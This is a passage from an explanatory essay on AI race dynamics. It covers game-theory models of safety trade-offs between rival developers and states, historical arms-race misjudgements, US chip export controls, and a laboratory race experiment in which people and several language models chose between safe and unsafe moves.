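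This assumption seems closer to AI as it is in 2026. Criminals can misuse a model from a company that is not ahead of Anthropic, and an open-weight developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. A leader's own caution therefore protects the world less than Armstrong's model implies.

The article also considers what happens if some governments mind disasters less than others. A careful state then takes fewer precautions when its rival is careless than when its rival is also careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to be more careful than autocracies because democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war. That is a reasonable guess, but how a government treats casualties in war is weak evidence of how it would treat the risk of a failed AI test.

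### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, a closer race is always more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different answer in *Safety Not Guaranteed* by asking when a state would deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. A state that is behind can wait until it learns how, or deploy what it has and accept the risk.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why hostility and the size of the gap both matter. Suppose a developer that is behind is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing. On Armstrong's scale, with an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth 0.4 and deploying is worth 0.48, so it deploys. With an enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth 0.7 and deploying is worth 0.69, so it waits.

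If the hostile laggard catches up, so that waiting gives it a 50% chance of winning, then waiting is worth 0.7 even at an enmity of 0.6. Deploying is still worth only 0.48, so it waits. A hostile laggard that is very far behind also waits. If deploying gives it only a 2% chance of winning, deploying is worth 0.37, less than the 0.4 it gets by conceding.

A competitor is therefore dangerous when it is behind, hates losing and is still capable enough to have a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues find that when states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. When hostility is only moderate, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous. People showed some of the same tendency in a laboratory game, where those who fell behind were more inclined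 to choose the unsafe option, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

This complicates any policy that relies on a technological lead. Holding back a rival's AI industry might make the rival give up, or it might leave the rival just close enough to take more risks to catch up. The effect depends on how hostile the rival is, and trying to hold it back could easily make it more hostile.

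Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. In the invented example, the laggard with an enmity of 0.3 waits when deploying carries a 10% chance of disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 5%, deploying becomes worth 0.725, more than the 0.7 it gets by waiting. The laggard therefore deploys, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 5% because the technology became safer. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It applies only when states were holding back from the riskiest technology. If they were going to use it anyway, making it safer reduces the risk.

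### A rival that was not there

Most of these calculations assume that competitors judge one another correctly. If a leader in Armstrong's model is 0.5 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, then with an enmity of 1 it will choose a safety level of 0.1, although it could have chosen 0.5 and kept its lead. The chance of disaster will then be 90% instead of 50%.

The usual historical example is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to delay to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team showed that the danger was improbable, but some members still worried until the first bomb went off. They went ahead partly because nobody knew how much progress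 Germany had made towards its own bomb.

Germany was hardly trying to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because his armaments chief and his physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late for the war. That same month the physicist Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the American project, was warning that German atomic bombs might fall in 1943. According to the article, the American scientists were nevertheless right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew.

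In November 1944, an Allied mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, who later wrote that this was eight months before the first American test. A leader in Armstrong's model who learned this would have slowed down and taken more care. The Americans kept going. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg for the view that the Americans continued to take unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose.

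The case supports only part of the theory. Fear of Germany clearly made the Americans hurry, and Einstein later said that he would not have helped if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. It is less clear that this fear led them to take fewer precautions, since they did examine the danger that worried Teller most. After Germany was out of the race, the programme continued because of its own momentum and the unfinished war with Japan. None of the models includes a competitor that keeps racing after it learns that it has no rivals.

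The Americans overestimated a rival again in the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead, and the United States sped up its missile production. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this example to illustrate the danger of secrecy when the gap between rivals is large. But it shows more about how fast the Americans built missiles than about how carefully they built them.

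The Bulletin warned in 2022 that talk of an "AI gap" with China could repeat these mistakes, because progress in AI is easy to fake and hard for outsiders to check. Open-weight models have since made bluffing harder, at least about the models a country releases. Rivals still have to guess what a secret military system or a company's unreleased model can do.

### What the models take for granted

The most important assumption is that safety precautions slow development. *Against racing to AGI*, an argument for cooperation by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), describes this assumption as central to the case against racing. Some precautions clearly do slow development, such as a month of testing before release. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to expect the delay to grow. AI makes work cheaper to produce, but people still need time to check it,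 so a company can profit from using work that nobody has checked.

Developers have selfish reasons to take some precautions, such as guarding an AI system against spies or training it to follow customers' instructions, and a rival might make them take more of these. Armstrong's model represents all precautions with a single number, s, and raising s always slows a team down. Such race models therefore apply best to precautions that mostly benefit other people, such as withholding a profitable system because strangers might misuse it.

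A race can also be dangerous when no company cuts its safety budget. In Gan's model, each company devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety and chooses only how fast to do research. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to control each new generation of AI. Three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit set to serve their joint interests would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If the companies instead devoted 25% of their computing power to safety without slowing down, the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a forecasting group's scenario, so only the comparison between the policies is informative.

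Gan also separates two reasons for going too fast. Each company wants to arrive first, and each bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. The second reason would lead companies to take too much risk even if they had no interest in winning. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra danger to competition in the main case, and 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. But Gan assumed how fast the companies race and worked out how much they must care about winning to go that fast, so these shares don't measure real companies' motives.

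Some assumptions in Armstrong's model suit companies better than states. Each team in the model both dislikes its rivals and decides how much testing to do, but in a national race, the government may fear the foreign power while a company sets the testing schedule. It is also unclear how many teams to count. In the simplest case with an enmity of 1, the risk is 50% if we count two teams, the United States and China, and 80% if we count five leading companies. A government could lower the number of teams by merging its own companies, but then it would have to decide how careful the merged company should be.

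A company can trim its precautions gradually, for example by running a test for two weeks instead of three, but governments mostly make cruder choices. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, therefore rebuild the model for two states that can either race or pause. In their version, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They treat the harm from a catastrophe separately from the harm of losing, and find that both states may prefer to pause if the catastrophe is bad enough. Setting enmity low in Armstrong's model has much the same effect, which is why that model also becomes safe when teams hardly mind losing.

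In the models, each competitor also has a fixed capability, so it can speed up only by taking less care. Real states can also spend more. When American officials wanted to respond to Japan in the 1980s, they asked Congress for money. A state that can buy enough chips and hire enough researchers may be able to keep both its precautions and its lead, although it might spend the money and still drop the precautions.

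Enmity may describe states better than companies. A state that loses may fear for its survival, whereas employees of a losing company can go to work for the winner. But enmity depends on the prize as well as on hatred. As Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, bitter enemies would not take great risks to be first with a slightly better tank. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people may overestimate what a state would gain by winning a race to AGI. If so, governments are acting as if enmity were higher than it needs to be.

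*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a disaster that would hit both states whichever one caused it. Holding back would not protect a state from its rival's mistakes, so the shared danger would not affect its decision to race. If its government also thought that coming second would be infinitely bad, it would give up every precaution that slowed it down. Few governments can believe that second place is infinitely bad, since they would have to prefer any risk of destroying their own country to it.

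Finally, the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they cannot respond to what the others do, whereas states watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that competitors who can respond to each other may both keep to a slower pace if the danger is high enough.

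## When does rivalry lead to restraint instead, and does a lead buy time for safety?

A shared danger can lead rivals to restrain themselves, but how great it has to be depends on what they expect of one another. Some people would rather not rely on a rival's restraint, and want the more careful country to get far enough ahead that it can slow down alone.

### Two companies and a safety threshold

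*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that researchers and institutions know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies are below the threshold. Once the stronger company is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk grows as that company's capability rises further above the threshold. Pausing does not end the danger immediately, because the existing systems remain.

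A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The companies may settle into racing, where both always go at full speed, or pacing, where they advance only as fast as safety does. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as a single rate and find three ranges. The example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

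| Danger of racing | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower limit comes from comparing two racing companies with the same two pacing. Racing makes each of them faster by 1 − g. Each gains α from its own extra speed and loses β from its rival's, so both earn more by racing unless the danger outweighs the difference between the gain and the loss. Below this limit, even a perfectly enforced slowdown would make them worse off. The upper limit applies to a company whose rival will race regardless. It suffers from the rival's progress either way, so it loses the full (1 − g)α by slowing down.

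Between the limits, each company will pace or race depending on which it expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company that is slightly ahead can slow down and let its rival catch up. If the rival will keep racing afterwards, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader does better to slow down.

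Companies are more likely to pace when safety research is faster, because they give up less speed by waiting for it. Patient companies are also more likely to pace, because the danger of a race grows over time. But if safety is too far behind, the leader races even when its rival is willing to pace, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much speed.

In the analysis so far, each company can see the other's progress, but in reality companies use new models internally before outsiders know about them. Suppose this delay is six months and safety advances half as fast as AI development at full speed. A company that secretly races for those six months gains a lead of three months' full-speed work over a rival that keeps its word. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it cannot make up the lost ground. When the danger is in the middle range, pacing therefore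 lasts only if the delay is short enough, though it can survive any delay when the danger is above the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

Their players are companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Some differences would make restraint easier for states. In a disaster the companies lose only profits, but a government would also lose citizens, and any concern for them favours pacing. States that care mostly about their rank also gain little when both speed up. β is then nearly as large as α, so the lower limit is close to zero and a joint slowdown makes sense even when the danger is modest. But the upper limit stays the same, and either state would still race if it expected the other to. States can also hide a military programme more easily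 than a company can hide a product.

### A speed limit for three companies

In Gan's model of three companies, the gap between 18 months of racing and 69 months under a common speed limit arises because a racing company demands a larger cut in risk for each extra month of delay. Gan adds up the monthly risks over the whole period. Under the common limit, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that sum by 0.25 percentage points, but a racing company requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 are needed because profits are worth less when they come later, 0.5 because the company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and 7.5 because delay worsens its chance of winning the market.

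Besides using figures from a forecasting group's scenario, Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable, and that half of what they compete for goes to a single winner. He then inferred the 7.5 points as the remaining amount needed to explain the assumed pace. No prize can explain that pace if the risk at full speed is below about 12%.

Gan's split between prize-seeking and ignored shared risk also depends on which one he removes first. Prize-seeking explains these shares of the extra risk that comes from racing:

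| | Risk at full speed: 75% | Risk at full speed: 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the prize first | 91% | 69% |
| Remove the prize second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The order in which the two motives are removed matters because they multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger in effect triples the weight of every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. In the 75% case, companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research. Without the prize, they would put in 0.33%. If they kept the prize but counted all the danger from their own research, they would put in 3.1%. Removing either motive eliminates most capability research, so most of the reduction is attributed to whichever is removed first.

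One company's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe less than a common rule does. When one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves. With a smaller prize, the other two might speed up instead.

Safety audits without a speed limit, such as those in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, do not slow the race in Gan's model, because a company that passes its audit still gains just as much by arriving early. If the audits made every company put 25% of its computing power into safety, the companies would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75% and leave none for customers. The risk would fall, but the race would go faster. This result is probably too strong, because companies in the model earn nothing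 from serving customers, while real companies need that revenue.

Gan leaves out foreign competitors. A speed limit for American companies would deal with the rivalry between them, but a Chinese company could use the extra months to catch up.

### Would a state stop if its rival did?

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state's choice between racing and pausing depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. According to their formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all contest where luck matters little will both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

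The pattern is much like Fudenberg and Koh's, although the two models share little else. In the middle range, the states need enough trust to stop together, but neither has to act against its own interests. Roussel and colleagues think such a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people take the danger more seriously. They cite open letters, government summits and a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity. But officials' choice depends on how they compare a catastrophe with losing to China, and this evidence does not show that.

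*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that a worse disaster does nothing to deter a race. Suppose that AI is worth 10 if it works, costs 1 to deploy and has an even chance of causing a disaster in which every state loses 10. The first state to deploy can expect 5 − 1 − 5 = −1. The other gets nothing if the AI works and suffers the same disaster if it does not, so it can expect −5. A state therefore deploys even though it expects a loss. If each state would lose 1,000 in the disaster, the two amounts are −496 and −500, so going first is still better by 4.

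The models differ on whether a state can reduce the danger by waiting. In the pre-emption model, a state that waits gets the follower's payoff of −5, because its rival deploys the same dangerous system instead. If waiting meant that nobody deployed yet, it would be worth 0 and the state would wait. Roussel and colleagues' model allows both states to pause, which removes the danger. If only one pauses, the chance of catastrophe falls slightly, from 15% to 12% in the evenly matched case, because the careful state might still win.

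The pre-emption model may suit the last days of a race, when each side believes that the other is about to deploy. It suits a years-long contest much less well, because a rival has time to notice a slowdown and respond. The model also assumes that the rival is determined to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that this is true of China, at least in its public position. They cite research which found that American companies and officials had constructed most of the story of a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

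The pre-emption model suggests sharing the prize as a remedy. In the example, a state would have no reason to go first if the follower received 40% of the value. In the same model, a worse disaster can make a state hurry more if it thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts those chances at 50% and 40%, a disaster with a harm of 10 adds 1 to the value of going first, and one with a harm of 1,000 adds 100. Both states can easily believe that their own AI is the safer one, and the case for an American lead rests on a similar belief.

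### The case for a lead

"The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), argues that a tight race between democracies and dictatorships would force both to abandon caution. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay well ahead and use part of its lead for safety when the most dangerous period came.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now makes the best-known version of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls on developers to slow capability growth so that safety work can keep up. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants the lead over China to be "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.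 These aims are consistent because a country that is further ahead can slow down for longer.

The main tool for keeping a US lead is limiting chip exports. The United States imposed its first sweeping limits in October 2022 (*A Costly Illusion of Control*, The Cairo Review). Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that of the factors Washington can control, access to advanced chips and the tools to make them matters most in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says stricter limits could give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry and might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

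That would be far more than the seven-month average that Epoch AI found, and China has kept narrowing the gap despite the limits, as NDTV points out. Anthropic answers that Chinese companies get around the limits by buying smuggled chips, renting American ones in Southeast Asian data centres, and training their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. When DeepSeek came close to the American frontier in early 2025, Amodei concluded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the limits mattered even more than before. This explanation may be right, but it makes the policy hard to judge, because even a narrow gap would count as a reason to tighten the limits rather than as evidence that they don't work.

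Chip limits buy time only if a lack of computing power is holding China back and the United States can close the loopholes. Renting chips remotely is especially hard to stop because American law covers the sale of a chip, not its use from abroad. The limits must also not push China into building a chip industry that soon makes them useless. China has avoided buying even the Nvidia chips that the Trump administration was willing to sell, to develop its own.

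Even a large lead would not last long if the leader used it to slow down. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Anthropic for a lead of one or two years. If a country used all of that lead to slow down, its rival would catch up just as the technology became most dangerous, but the country would gain the safety research done in the meantime, which could be considerable. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays all three companies by at most 12 months cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. If all three were American and more than a year ahead of everyone else, they could accept that delay without falling behind. At the end of 2026, the lead over the best open-weight Chinese models is only three or four months.

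### How the other side responds

A lead makes the leader feel safer but might make its rival more reckless. Roussel and colleagues' formulas allow a rough comparison. Suppose that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both behave alike, it pauses whatever its rival does. The rival races because that is its best hope of catching up. The rival then wins 38% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. Two evenly matched states might both pause, with no risk, or both race, with a 15% risk. In this example, a lead therefore prevents both states from racing, but it also prevents them from both pausing.

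Anthropic expects a lead to have a better effect on China. It argues that Washington will negotiate most successfully from a position of strength, and supports talks with Chinese experts on safety. This could work if China's leaders concluded that they could not catch up and preferred an agreement to staying behind permanently. China's first response was not encouraging. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry condemned the September essay, which called for a slowdown and also asked Washington to withhold chips. One hostile statement does not show what China would accept in private, but a request to slow down is less persuasive when it comes with a plan to keep the other side behind.

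Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI would consist of. A slightly better model does not guarantee military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and much else. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is a fair objection to the view that a lead would be both decisive and safe.

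### Cheap precautions and faster progress

Some precautions may cost so little that nobody needs a lead to afford them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates that safety testing would add about 0.1% to the cost of training GPT-6. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, have annual budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million by his estimate. OpenAI might have to spend $25 million to do the same work itself, while training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would bring the added cost closer to 1%.

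If a 1% higher cost also meant 1% more time, a model that took a year to build would arrive less than four days late. Even the shortest estimates of the American lead are much longer than that. If Alexander's numbers are about right, competition with China is a poor reason for a company to skip such tests.

Alexander's argument works only for precautions of about this size, not for a month's delay or for holding back a finished model. He anticipates the objection that activists start with small requests and move on to larger ones. Amodei's extra year or two is a much larger request, and the low cost of testing doesn't mean the United States could take that long and stay ahead. The two arguments are compatible, because ordinary testing needs almost no lead, while a long slowdown needs a bigger one than the United States has.

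In *Racing toward clarity*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between rival states more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay, along with other work, for the idea that AGI could give governments better information and help them monitor arms agreements and judge crises less emotionally. States often stumble into wars because they misjudge each other, so this would be a real benefit.

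A faster race would bring stability only if AGI gave sound advice and officials trusted it for good reasons. Both sides would also need similar systems, or the weaker one would have new reasons for fear. Most importantly, getting AGI sooner would have to be safer than getting it later. That might be true if the years of uncertainty before AGI are the most dangerous, since a race would shorten them. But the better information and monitoring that AGI could provide would be just as useful if it came a few years later with more testing.

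### What racing could cost

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would be dangerous even for a country that expected to win. It would give researchers less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It would also divert money from that work, discourage American and Chinese researchers from sharing what they learn about safety, and encourage secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Officials might accept a considerable risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat. If so, speeding up to stay ahead uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide for safety.

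This conclusion holds only if advanced AI is hard enough to control that the lost time matters, and if the race actually speeds up development or takes resources from safety. In the 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Nobody knows how far extra time would reduce that danger, but Amodei believes a year or two could reduce it greatly, so he has little reason to object to this part of the argument. He disagrees about whether one country can gain that time without provoking a faster race.

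The risk of war is more speculative. Armies may hand more decisions to machines and leave people less time to think in a crisis. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side may believe it would win. A state might also fear that a rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find them, but a state that wrongly expected such a nuclear attack could still strike first. Even without these fears, the two powers could fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

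Rendall and colleagues offer good reasons to doubt that either power would start a war to stop the other's AI programme. Both have nuclear weapons, and many officials still think of superintelligence as science fiction. That disbelief makes war less likely, but it also makes governments less careful about losing control of it. War would probably become more likely if one side pulled far ahead and the other came to believe the lead was decisive. Aschenbrenner's plan depended on China not attacking first and not refusing American terms afterwards.

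### Would the leader slow down?

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of it to slow down and take precautions. Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 said that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but it did not commit anyone to slowing down. Amodei's essay in September went further, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. President Trump supports keeping the lead but opposes slowing down to use it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that the United States must not lose its advantage because "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, there is never a good time to slow down, since any delay for safety would help China catch up.

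The lead also belongs to a country, but companies decide how fast to develop AI, and the leading American companies' nearest rivals are mostly American. Wider chip limits on China would not change that, and could even speed up the American race if investors concluded that the winner would face no foreign competition. American companies would have to slow down together to turn a national lead into time for safety. Amodei proposes this as the second of three steps, after letting independent evaluators into each company and before seeking an agreement with China. He acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of cooperation are legally difficult and would need government support.

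## Do people take more risks when they fall behind in an experimental race?

The formal models show how sensible competitors could end up taking too much risk, but people do not always behave as game theory predicts. To test this, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid pairs of strangers to race each other online, and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people respond to a rival's risky choices by taking risks themselves. The evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks is much weaker than the title suggests.

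### The game

Each player ran an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices and positions. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

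Unsafe also paid more straight away. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

At the end of the race, the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no setback and kept the small payments from each round.

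These rules create much the same trap as in the formal models. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60%, while the other gets 8.6. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 27.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses and planned tests in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

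Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, although it was worth 27 points in one version and 7 in the other if both players always chose Unsafe. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked everyone to pick one of six gambles on a coin flip, ranging from a certain 28 points to a flip that paid either 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

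The researchers then added the version with a maximum risk of 10%. Players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference from either of the other versions in a simple comparison. However, the researchers ran the three versions one after another, and the mix of players differed. In the 10% version, 69% of players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in choices was no longer significant in an analysis that allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people respond to the size of the danger.

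Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which players copy the strategies that earn the most. When the simulated players reliably copied higher-earning strategies, nearly all of them chose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% and Safe at 90%. The simulation best matched the real players when the influence of earnings on copying was 200 times weaker.

### Responding to a rival's risks

When the planned tests found nothing, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. This exploratory analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

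The clearest pattern was that people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. A rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by between 1.8 and 2.4, depending on what else the analysis included (log-odds coefficients of 0.607 to 0.863). This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to between 65% and 70%.

Exploratory findings need more caution than preregistered ones. A researcher who tests twenty relationships, none of them real, will on average find one that passes the usual 5% threshold for significance. Preregistering a test removes the temptation to keep looking until something passes. A pattern found afterwards is a good reason to run another experiment, but it seldom settles a question.

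The response to a rival's choices deserves more trust than most exploratory findings. It was significant in every version of the main analysis, and chance alone would produce a pattern this strong in at most about one case in 500. It also fits many earlier experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people can cooperate or exploit each other. Players in those experiments often copy the other's last move. But the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of 0.282, and narrowly missed significance in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which accounts for each pair's general tendency to take risks. Some of the apparent response may therefore come from differences between bold and careful pairs.

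### Being ahead or behind

The effect of a player's position depends on the analysis. The researchers ran four versions that included position. A negative coefficient means players chose Unsafe less often the further ahead they were.

| Can the factors affect one another? | Includes the player's first choice? | Coefficient for each step ahead | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | +0.106 | No |
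| No | Yes | +0.065 | No |
| Yes | No | −0.238 | No |
| Yes | Yes | −0.296 | Barely (p = 0.048) |

Only the last version supports the paper's title, and its estimate of −0.296 applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is +0.170, meaning that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Recent Unsafe choices were common, since players chose Unsafe about 58% of the time.

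The effect of falling behind is hard to measure in this game because Unsafe choices move a player forward. Players who like taking risks therefore tend to get ahead, which could hide a tendency for players to take more risks when they are behind. The researchers acknowledge that their figures show associations but do not establish causes. A better test would give a randomly chosen player a head start.

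The state of the race is also a poor predictor of what any one person will do next. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, used the same data to train a program to predict people's choices from both players' last moves, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. With Safe and Unsafe choices weighted equally, the program was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

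### Everybody had a rival

The experiment cannot show whether having a rival led anyone to choose Unsafe, because every player had a rival and the prize always went to whoever was ahead. Unsafe also paid more in each round, so some people would probably have chosen it even if they were playing alone. A control group could have run the same company for a prize that did not depend on beating anyone. If that group had also chosen Unsafe 58% of the time, we would conclude that competition made no difference.

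The game also left out harm to other people. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, but the fear about AI is that one developer's mistake could hurt its rivals and everyone else. This difference greatly changes the incentives. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and one player always chooses Unsafe. An opponent who starts with Safe and then copies every move stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 points in nine rounds, while the winner can expect only 11.8. Losing on purpose is therefore the better strategy. That could hardly be true if the winner's setback also hit the loser. People might take more care if their choices could hurt strangers, or less care if the damage fell on somebody else.

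The players were also individuals, with two minutes for each decision and a £2 prize. In a state, many officials argue over a decision and may have to answer for the result. This may make states more careful, but officials who all fear the same enemy can also press each other to act. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### Language models in the same race

Pham's team, which included Fernández Domingos and Han, also had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the models' share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54%.

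Most of the models played in fewer ways than people did. A program sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people used all eleven. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's races followed just three. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, because 52% of its races fitted none of the patterns, a higher share than for people or any other model. Some models also changed their choices with the level of risk far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%, which is arguably better play than the human average.

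The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. The share of Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although a simple reading of the theory suggests it would. For GPT-5-nano the share was 16%, 27% and 22%, and for GPT-5.4-nano it stayed between 83% and 87%. This is weak evidence against the theory, because adding players also changed the payments for each round, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

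In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the researchers told it to play an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the leaders in these races had got ahead by choosing Unsafe often. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

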